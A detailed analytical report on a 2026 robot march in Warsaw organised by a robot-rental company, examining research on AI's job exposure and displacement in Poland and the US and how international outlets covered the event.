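Korgul and colleagues used an American index that describes each occupation by how much it needs each of 52 human abilities. People recruited online judged how closely each ability was related to ten uses of AI, including translation, image recognition and playing strategy games. An occupation scores high if it depends on abilities that AI also has. Korgul's team matched the American scores to 121 groups of Polish occupations and counted the people in the 20 highest-scoring groups.

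The choice of 20 groups strongly affects the total. The twentieth group, general office clerks, has 488,300 people, so a list of 19 groups would have given about 3.19 million people, or 19% of workers. The NASK study instead counts every occupation above its cut-offs, however many there are.

The two studies also disagree about who is most exposed. Finance specialists, lawyers, managers and university teachers rank high in the Polish Economic Institute's study, and 82% of the people in its top 20 groups have a degree. The American index it uses doesn't distinguish between AI doing a task and AI helping with it, so a lawyer who works faster with AI counts the same as one whom AI replaces. NASK's index measures exposure to automation and ranks clerks highest, which makes it the better guide to who might lose work. It also uses Polish task descriptions, which is an advantage because Korgul and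 colleagues caution that American data may not fit Polish jobs.

The share of Polish workers exposed to AI is 5%, 22% or 30%, depending on the definition of exposure. None of these figures is a forecast of job losses, and Korgul and colleagues tell readers not to treat their total as the number of jobs AI will replace.

### From exposure to job losses

To turn exposure into displacement, the actual loss of jobs, someone has to make several more assumptions. A simple formula multiplies them:

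jobs lost = workers × exposed share × share whose employer adopts AI × share of their work that AI takes over × (1 − share offset by new demand)

Suppose Poland has 17 million workers and 30% of them, about 5 million, are in exposed jobs. If 20% of those work for an employer that adopts AI seriously, AI affects 1 million people. If AI does a fifth of their work, employers need 200,000 fewer full-time workers for the same output. But AI also makes some services cheaper, so customers buy more of them, and companies create new work such as checking AI output. If these effects offset half the loss, the net loss is 100,000 jobs, or 0.6% of the total.

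These round numbers are only an illustration. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption changed | From | To | Net jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 100,000 |
| Share whose employer adopts AI | 20% | 60% | 300,000 |
| Share of work AI takes over | 20% | 50% | 250,000 |
| Share of work AI takes over | 20% | 5% | 25,000 |
| Offset from new demand | Half | None | 200,000 |
| Offset from new demand | Half | All | 0 |

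With 60% adoption, half the work gone and no new demand, 1.5 million jobs would be lost, far more than Kuliś's figure. If new demand more than made up for the loss, employment would rise. The 30% figure is compatible with all of these results, so it can't support a forecast by itself.

For Kuliś's million jobs to be lost from the 5 million exposed to AI, AI would have to reach 80% of them and do half the work in those jobs, and new demand would have to replace only half of what was lost. That could conceivably happen over a couple of decades, but nothing in the Polish data comes close to it. If only the 817,500 most exposed jobs are counted, the losses would fall short of a million even if every employer adopted AI and it took over every task.

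The formula also leaves out how quickly jobs are lost. A loss of 100,000 jobs over ten years could happen almost entirely through retirement, but the same loss in one year would leave many people registering as unemployed. Company size is missing too. If AI takes over a fifth of bookkeeping work, a company with 50 bookkeepers can do without ten, while a company with only one may keep that person and give them other work.

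The adoption rate is the easiest assumption to check. In NASK's survey of December 2024, 9.4% of workers said their workplace had introduced generative AI and another 19% said it planned to. Yet 46.3% had used such tools for work at least once, so many people were trying AI before their employers had plans for it. Both figures are old and probably too low now, but they suggest that few Polish companies had reorganised work around AI when Kuliś's source appeared.

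### Small effects on employment so far

American researchers have better data than Polish ones on what has actually happened to jobs. Notes from Poland contrasted the march with *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 analysis from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Erika McEntarfer, who co-wrote it, ran the US government's labour statistics bureau until August 2025. The analysis mostly reviews other studies, with one updated calculation from a national household survey.

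That calculation divides occupations into five groups by exposure. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the most exposed group and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were causing mass dismissals, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group. A generally weaker labour market is the likelier cause.

Surveys of employers also show little effect on jobs so far. About 20% of American firms use AI, according to the US Census Bureau's survey, and only 5% report any effect on employment, split equally between gains and losses. In another survey, 80% of executives said their AI investments had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity. A large Danish study, which linked workers' use of AI to data on their employers, found that AI changed how people spent their working time but not their employment, hours or pay. This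 result is probably the most relevant to Poland because Denmark is also in the EU, but it dates from 2025 and covers earlier AI.

SIEPR also cites a finding that companies that adopted AI increased employment by 10% in the following two years. However, growth may have led these companies to adopt AI rather than the other way round, because growing companies have more money to spend on new software.

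Comparing unemployment rates between occupations can also miss the people whom employers have stopped hiring. Statisticians usually assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so graduates who have never had a job don't belong to any occupation. SIEPR reports that unemployment among recent American graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and says AI may be part of the reason.

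### The missing first jobs

The best evidence of harm comes from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of different ages within each group.

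Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while it grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed groups therefore fell by about 19% relative to the others. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

Companies did this by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing them. That matters for Democratism's demand to protect jobs, because redundancy rules do not help people who were never hired.

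The decline also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of requests to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. Young people's employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second, where workers over 40 did slightly better. Kuliś's forecast assumes that employers will mainly use AI to replace people, which already looks plausible for beginners in some occupations.

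But AI may not be the cause, or not the only one. Hiring in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, after American interest rates rose but before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson told the business magazine Fortune (2026) that interest rates can't explain the pattern, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, are the least exposed to AI. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology companies or allow for remote work.

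Education is harder to rule out. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything that reduced demand for young graduates would look like an effect of AI. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed groups is about 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 once the researchers allow for the share of graduates in each occupation. When they also allow for interest rates and remote work, the gap is 8 points, which could be due to chance. Adjusting for education may remove part of a real effect, since AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. Still, the headline figure of 19% looks more like an upper estimate than a settled one.

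The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators rather than proof of cause. But the trend is hard to dismiss. The shortfall rose from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked. Fortune reports that it has been growing by roughly half a percentage point a month, though the increase between those two dates averages a little over a third of a point.

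This is consistent with the SIEPR findings. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their employment barely changes the total. Across all ages, employment rose by 6% in the whole sample and by 4% in the most exposed group.

A similar change in Poland would probably affect young women most. According to Troszyński and colleagues, 47.8% of working women aged 15 to 24 are in exposed jobs, compared with 22.7% of working men that age. Among workers under 25, 39.9% think they will have to change occupation.

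### The Polish labour market in 2026

Poland has no equivalent of the ADP study. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025) write in *Ekspozycja pracowników na sztuczną inteligencję (SI) a poziom rozwoju gospodarczego* ("Workers' exposure to AI and the level of economic development") that AI's actual effects are hard to study because of problems with the data on where companies invest in AI and use it. General statistics can at least rule out a collapse in employment.

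Registered unemployment, which counts people registered at a labour office, was 5.8% in October 2026, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Polish unemployment remains unchanged in October* (2026). Economists expected a seasonal rise over the winter, so a higher figure in January would not by itself be a sign of job losses from AI.

The labour force survey, which counts people who have no job and are looking for one, gives a lower rate but a clearer rise. Money.pl's *Bezrobocie w Polsce znów w górę. Nowe dane potwierdzają problem* (2026) ("Unemployment in Poland up again") reports 3.5% in the third quarter, up from 3.2% in the second and higher than a year earlier. The increase over the quarter is roughly 50,000 people. Part of it could be due to AI, but the figure doesn't separate jobs lost to AI from jobs lost for other reasons, such as a fall in factory orders.

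In September, 907,000 people were registered as unemployed, according to CEO Magazyn Polska's *Bezrobocie w Polsce wyniosło 5,8 proc. W części powiatów przekracza 17 proc* (2026). If all 817,500 people in NASK's top category lost their jobs and registered, that number would almost double. The same article gives an unemployment rate of 1.4% in the county around Poznań and 22.2% in Szydłowiec county. Korgul and colleagues link high exposure to AI with big cities and their office jobs, so such differences reflect the long-standing weakness of some local economies more than AI.

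Hiring looks worse than unemployment. Money.pl's *Najnowsze dane o bezrobociu. Ministerstwo pokazało liczby* (2026) ("The latest unemployment data") reports that job offers were falling and that more people were registered as unemployed than a year earlier. wGospodarce's *Rynek pracy zamrożony! Nie zwalniają, ale i nie zatrudniają* ("Labour market frozen! They aren't firing, but they aren't hiring either") describes companies that have neither hired nor laid off staff for many months.

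A frozen job market could result from AI replacing junior staff, or from employers delaying hiring because they are nervous about orders. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, American hiring and dismissals have both fallen since 2022, in occupations with high and low exposure to AI. Whatever its cause, a frozen market hurts beginners most, because they need someone to hire them. In June 2026 Notes from Poland reported that experts considered the Polish labour market to be in good shape despite the rise in unemployment, which may well be true for people who already have work.

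Poland's workforce is also shrinking. Polityka Insight's *Rynek pracy a rewolucja cyfrowa. Wpływ AI i nowych technologii* ("The labour market and the digital revolution") treats demography as the most important influence on the supply of workers. If the workforce shrank by 1% a year, Poland would lose about 170,000 workers annually, more than the 100,000 jobs in the example above. Companies could then use AI for work they couldn't find people to do.

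This helps only if AI is useful in the occupations that run short of staff. Korgul and colleagues cite research suggesting that it might be, since the occupations with the largest forecast shortages tend to be those most exposed to AI. That is good news for Poland as a whole, and it supports what Delta Robots told its customers in 2025 better than what Kuliś said a year later. But those shortages, such as the one expected as a generation of accountants retires, are more than a decade away, which is too late for someone who leaves university in 2027.

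### What would show who is right

The argument against alarm is that the predicted job losses haven't appeared. Generative AI had been widely available for almost four years when the robots marched. Adoption is further along in the United States than NASK's survey found in Poland. If AI were about to cause the unprecedented shock that Kuliś described, there should be some sign of it in total US employment, and there is none. The prediction can't be refuted if its defenders answer "not yet" every year.

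The case for alarm is that AI has improved since the available data were collected. AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems in a standard test of software engineering in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, according to figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. Models have improved greatly since then. NASK's index relies on ratings from 2025 or earlier, before companies could hand long pieces of office work to AI agents, so it may well understate current exposure. Brookings, an American think tank, also says that which occupations are most exposed may change as AI's abilities and costs change.

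But companies adopt technology more slowly than laboratories develop it. SIEPR notes that American firms invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s but saw little economic benefit until the late 1990s, because they also had to retrain staff and reorganise. A similar delay with AI would mean that the calm of 2026 is weak evidence of what 2036 will be like. It would also give Poland time to prepare, which Kuliś fears it lacks.

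Several findings would help to decide between these views:

- **Young office workers.** If employment of people in their early twenties fell among Polish invoice clerks and proofreaders but not among roofers, and the gap opened only after employers adopted AI, Kuliś's warning would be much stronger. If it fell equally in all these occupations, weak hiring would be the better explanation.
- **Experienced workers.** American employers have so far mostly left them alone. Rising dismissals of accountants in their forties would suggest that AI was replacing whole jobs and not just the simple tasks that companies used to give to beginners.
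- **A recovery in hiring.** If companies start to recruit again and young office workers benefit as much as others, AI was probably not the main cause of their difficulties. If vacancies return everywhere except in exposed occupations, it probably was.
- **Similar companies with and without AI.** A comparison of their staff numbers over several years would be the most direct test, provided that the companies had been growing at the same rate beforehand.

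Poland could do much of this work itself. Its social insurance office, ZUS, holds employees' ages and occupations, and researchers could match these records with NASK's scores to produce a Polish version of the ADP study. NASK could also repeat its workplace survey. If the share of workplaces with generative AI had risen from 9.4% to 50% and employment in exposed jobs had hardly changed, researchers would have good reason to doubt Kuliś's forecast. If the share were still only 15%, they could conclude very little from stable employment, because most employers would not yet have tried to replace anyone.

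## What the coverage told readers and what the march changed

Few people who read about the march learned anything about the research on jobs, and many never learned that a robot rental company had started the campaign. What they learned depended on which outlet they read, and often on which outlet it had copied.

Al Jazeera English covered the event in a short post on X, which Notes from Poland and TechSpot embedded in their articles. The other outlets in the table published articles, though Polskie Radio's was only a few paragraphs accompanying an audio report.

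| Outlet | Organiser | Robot company's role | Publicity value | Evidence on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFP | Democratism, Kuliś | Mentions Kuliś's post at an unnamed robotics company | None mentioned | None |
| Al Jazeera, post on X | "Campaigners" | None mentioned | None mentioned | None |
| Hajdari, Euronews | Democratism, but "Polish company" in the headline | Names Delta Robots as the robots' builder | Likens the scene to a product demonstration | None |
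| IntelliNews | Democratism, "a social movement" | None mentioned | None mentioned | None |
| Notes from Poland | Democratism | Delta Robots launched the initiative | Quotes Kuliś's admission | Stanford analysis |
| Polskie Radio, web text | Kuliś | None mentioned | None mentioned | None |
| Super Express | Delta Robots and Democratism | Joint organiser | Reports that the organisers work in robotics | Kuliś's figures, with no source |
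| TechSpot | Democratism | None mentioned | None mentioned | Examples from other countries |

Notes from Poland gave readers by far the most information for judging the campaign. Hajdari's headline accurately described the protest as run by a company, but the article credits Democratism and never explains that Delta Robots had launched the group, though a careful reader could have worked that out.

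Polskie Radio is the most surprising case, because a Polish public broadcaster was well placed to find out who Kuliś was. Its English text shares some wording with Hajdari's, including the joke of calling him the "(human) organiser", so its editors had probably seen an article that named Delta Robots and Weegree. They left out both names. They added a quotation in which Kuliś speaks as someone who works in high tech, but a reader could have taken him for a worried programmer.

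TechSpot wrote more about jobs than AFP did. It mentioned Amazon's warehouse robots, BMW's plan to use humanoids from the manufacturer Figure, and a warning from Hyundai's union of a "huge employment shock" if the carmaker brought in robots. It also cited a prediction by the chief executive of Arm, a chip designer, that AI-powered robots would replace most factory workers within five to ten years. These are mostly plans and forecasts, and Arm's chief executive, like Kuliś, has a conflict of interest, because Arm could sell more chip designs if the forecast came true. TechSpot also referred to tens of thousands of layoffs at American technology firms that were focusing on automation and paying for AI infrastructure. Those are two different causes, since a worker laid off to help pay for a data centre has not been replaced by a machine.

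Several outlets illustrated the story with pictures that did not show the march. Hajdari's article opens with a robot dancing at a trade fair in Berlin, labelled as a file photo. Polskie Radio and the Greek HuffPost used stock images, and Malinowski's article on Instalki.pl opens with a picture that the site says was generated by AI. The display in Warsaw was fairly static, so someone who saw the dancing robot first would have overestimated what the machines outside the ministry did that day.

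### One dispatch in many countries

AFP's dispatch reached far more people than any Polish article about the march because news agencies sell their articles to other outlets to republish. Κολυβά's Greek version was online by 19:38 Warsaw time, about five hours after the Super Express article, and The Straits Times published the English text at 21:49. The Star in Malaysia, Citizen Digital in Kenya and Nukta also carried the dispatch.

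An omission in an agency's text spreads in the same way. AFP named Delta Robots, the business behind the march, only in the photo caption that Nukta printed. The Star and The Straits Times chose wider shots with captions that mention no company, so whether readers in Asia saw the name depended on which photo an editor picked.

AFP mentions Kuliś's two businesses, a useful hint of a commercial interest, but it does so near the end of the article and doesn't connect the businesses with the robots on the street or the group that organised them.

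Editors and rewriters also added their own material to the dispatch. Nukta inserted subheadings, including one about why Poland is protesting against AI, which makes the march sound like a nationwide protest. The Greek version compares the robots to experienced activists.

The largest changes came in Ukraine, where the news site 24 Kanal rewrote the story from Tech Xplore, a science news site. Its headline describes a pack of robots holding a rally against AI. The introduction adds that the technology threatens to leave millions of people without work, a number that AFP's dispatch doesn't contain. Kuliś had told AFP that "we may soon have a problem", which in 24 Kanal's version became a belief that delay would lead to catastrophic consequences. Some of the panic that critics accused the organisers of manufacturing was the work of people who had never spoken to them. (Kuliś did use stronger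 language with Polish reporters, but 24 Kanal was not quoting those interviews.)

Another Ukrainian site, InternetUA, published a much better account the next day. Its text came from ua.news, which had summarised Notes from Poland, and it kept the mention of Delta Robots, Kuliś's admission about publicity and the low number of signatures. Its headline was also more careful, describing people using robots in a campaign for regulation. Neither Ukrainian article included original reporting from Warsaw, so what readers learned depended on the source each site used.

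InternetUA copied the better source, including its mistaken claim that the AI law was still a draft. AFP had avoided this mistake.

### "Robots protest against AI"

AFP's headline in The Straits Times was about robots protesting "rampant AI". "Rampant" does not appear in the slogans AFP quoted or in Kuliś's remarks to the agency. It suggests technology that has escaped control, which worried Gawkowski more than the organisers. Some other sites used a shorter version of the headline, in which the robots were protesting simply against AI.

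That version leaves out the people, so readers have no reason to ask who they were and what they sold. It also misstates the demand. Someone who read only the headline would think that somebody in Poland wanted less AI, when the group was asking for rules and help for workers.

A short headline can be more informative. *30 robots protest over AI threats to job in Poland* (Agbo, 2026), in the Nigerian newspaper The Sun, at least mentioned employment. Hajdari's headline opened with the joke "Robot revolt?" but still mentioned the company and the demand for stricter rules.

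Some outlets used quotation marks to signal that robots cannot really protest. Polskie Radio put them around "protest" in its headline, as did Notes from Poland in *Robots "protest" in Warsaw to demand regulation of AI and automation* (2026). Notes from Poland dropped them in its first sentence but mentioned the human organisers in the next. Super Express put them around "protesting", but its headline announced a robot revolt without them. AFP put them around "chanting", and around "protesting" when it quoted Kuliś. TechSpot made the point explicitly, writing that the word was "doing a lot of heavy lifting".

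Hardly anyone will believe that 30 machines decided to go to a ministry, so the quotation marks around "protest" address the less important misunderstanding. They don't correct the belief, which many people could hold, that a group of concerned citizens sent the machines. Al Jazeera's post attributed the march to "campaigners", IntelliNews to a social movement and TechSpot to a group that wanted a public debate. These descriptions aren't exactly false, but each omits the fact most likely to change a reader's mind about the event.

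### What was already planned

Malinowski judged the protest partly successful because Gawkowski came out to speak to the participants. Most petitioners do not get a conversation with the responsible minister, so this was an achievement for a new group. But it required very little of Gawkowski. He could agree that the subject was serious, mention work his department was already doing, and appear in the same international coverage as the robots.

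The AI Commission and the sandboxes that Gawkowski announced at the march were already planned. The law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Poland* had listed sandboxes and funding for smaller companies among the measures in the planned law. Even the pop-culture website Geek Vibes Nation had discussed the sandbox in February 2026, and doubted that it would have room for every Polish start-up that might want a place.

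Gawkowski had also warned about uncontrolled AI before the march. When the government approved the draft law months earlier, he argued that the rules would keep the public safe if AI became difficult to control, according to *Poland Cybersecurity Draft AI Law Adopted*, a note from the US International Trade Administration. He already supported the law, and the march gave him an occasion to repeat his case for it.

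The official steps that came after 7 September, such as the AI Commission's meeting and the start of its inspection powers, also followed the law's timetable and would have happened without the march.

Evidence that the march had influence would have to be an action the law did not already require, such as the ministry inviting the National Labour Inspectorate to advise the AI Commission or passing Democratism's three questions to the labour ministry. AFP, Hajdari, IntelliNews and Notes from Poland report no such commitment from Gawkowski and no date for a second meeting. Their articles appeared within about a day of the march, so they cover what he offered on the spot but not what officials did later in the autumn.

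Pamela Krzypkowska set out inspection priorities at the Senate hearing eight days after the march. As Rzeczpospolita reported them, none concerned job losses, the march's main subject.

In a Facebook post that IntelliNews quoted, Democratism set the modest goal of getting the public's attention. The march achieved that within hours. Kuliś's hope of an international movement is harder to fulfil because it requires members in other countries, not just the international coverage that the march received immediately.

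### A protest with people in it

On Friday 6 November 2026, two months after the march, residents, trade unionists and environmentalists demonstrated outside the Sejm against large data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI and other online services. Super Express' *Protest przed Sejmem. Nie chcą gigantycznych serwerowni obok domów* ("Protest outside the Sejm. They don't want gigantic server farms next to their homes") reports that they wanted the authorities to halt new projects and review building permits already granted. They also asked for rules to protect people, the environment and jobs. Their worries included electricity, water and energy bills.

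The residents of Reguły, one of the places involved, had been fighting a data centre for four years, so they did not get the idea of protesting from Delta Robots, although both groups asked the state for rules and mentioned jobs. Super Express also places the residents' protest among others across Europe.

The comparison is still useful, because the November protesters had much of what Democratism lacked. They included trade unionists and people who would live next to the buildings, and their demands were specific. A minister can answer a row of robots by saying that people come first, but a request to suspend building permits is harder to satisfy with words, because officials either suspend them or they don't. The robots' one advantage was that newspapers in Singapore and Nigeria covered them.

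### Do unusual protests win support?

In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments in which participants learned about campaigners who used either moderate tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking a motorway or damaging property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. In all six, participants supported movements less when they used the more extreme tactics. In five, they also became less favourable to the cause itself. The main explanation was that participants found it harder to identify with the protesters.

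These results apply only partly to the Warsaw march. In the experiments, "extreme" meant harmful or highly disruptive, while the robot march was odd but harmless. It blocked no traffic, and passers-by could walk past or take a photograph. The research therefore gives no reason to think that the march put people off, but it also doesn't show that the march won anyone over.

The part about identification is more awkward for Democratism. If people support protesters they can imagine being, a crowd of robots is at a disadvantage. An office clerk can see herself in another clerk with a placard, but probably not in an Agibot A3. The experiments did not include machines, so this is a guess, though it would fit the fact that the campaign got worldwide publicity but only 61 signatures.

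Recent Polish protests suggest the same about disruption. Writing in the left-wing magazine Krytyka Polityczna, Brykalska (2026) compares two stunts in *Rzut tortem, sztuczna kupa i granice społecznej akceptacji protestu* ("A thrown cake, fake poo and the limits of public acceptance of protest"). People were delighted when the politician Jacek Jaśkowiak was hit in the face with a cake, but outraged when the climate movement Jazda left fake excrement at the home of the influencer Andziaks. Brykalska argues that Poles know change is necessary but are attached to private property and personal freedom, so they tolerate only activists who demand nothing of anyone else.

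Two stunts are weak evidence, and a cake in the face is hardly gentler than a dirty wall. But if Brykalska is right, the robot march was close to an ideal protest for a Polish audience because it damaged nothing and onlookers didn't have to do anything. That may also be its weakness, since people can easily enjoy and then forget a protest that doesn't inconvenience them.

None of this tests what happens when people find out that a company is behind a campaign. Researchers could use the coverage of the march to test that, giving one group of Poles the AFP text and another the same text with two added sentences, one stating that Delta Robots launched Democratism and the other quoting Kuliś on publicity. They could ask both groups whether they trusted the organisers and, separately, whether they wanted stronger protection for workers. The second answer matters more. If knowing about the company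 lowered trust in Kuliś but left support for the policy unchanged, the omissions in the coverage did little harm to the debate. If support fell too, Delta Robots' involvement hurt the cause the company wanted to promote.

### What Poles think about AI and jobs

A University of Warsaw survey suggests that Democratism's general message has a fair amount of support. The most common view, held by 40% of respondents, was that the state needed to regulate and supervise the technology. But supervision is a broad idea, and a person could want the state to check medical software and have no opinion about redundancy pay.

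Poles seemed more unsure than frightened about AI's effect on work. When the survey asked whether AI would lead to useful new occupations, sceptics outnumbered optimists but made up only 23.2% of respondents, so more than half must have had no clear view either way. An undecided public is probably a better audience for a group that says it wants to start a debate.

Many workers under 25 told NASK's researchers that they expected to change occupation, and these workers seem to have a more definite view. They might welcome help with retraining, but they may not fear unemployment, since some people in their early twenties plan to leave their first job anyway.

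The University of Warsaw's respondents were also fairly relaxed about robots. Most accepted robots that perform medical procedures, and more supported than opposed robots as carers, though there was noticeable resistance. Driverless cars were the exception, with 44% against and 28% in favour. People apparently judge these machines by the task, and a driverless car's mistake can kill a bystander.

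These answers cannot show whether the march changed anyone's opinion. That would require asking similar groups of people the same questions shortly before and shortly after 7 September. The answers do suggest that a campaign against robots would have struggled in Poland, and that one asking for rules had a better chance. The headlines about robots protesting against AI attributed the less popular position to Democratism, although the group had never taken it.
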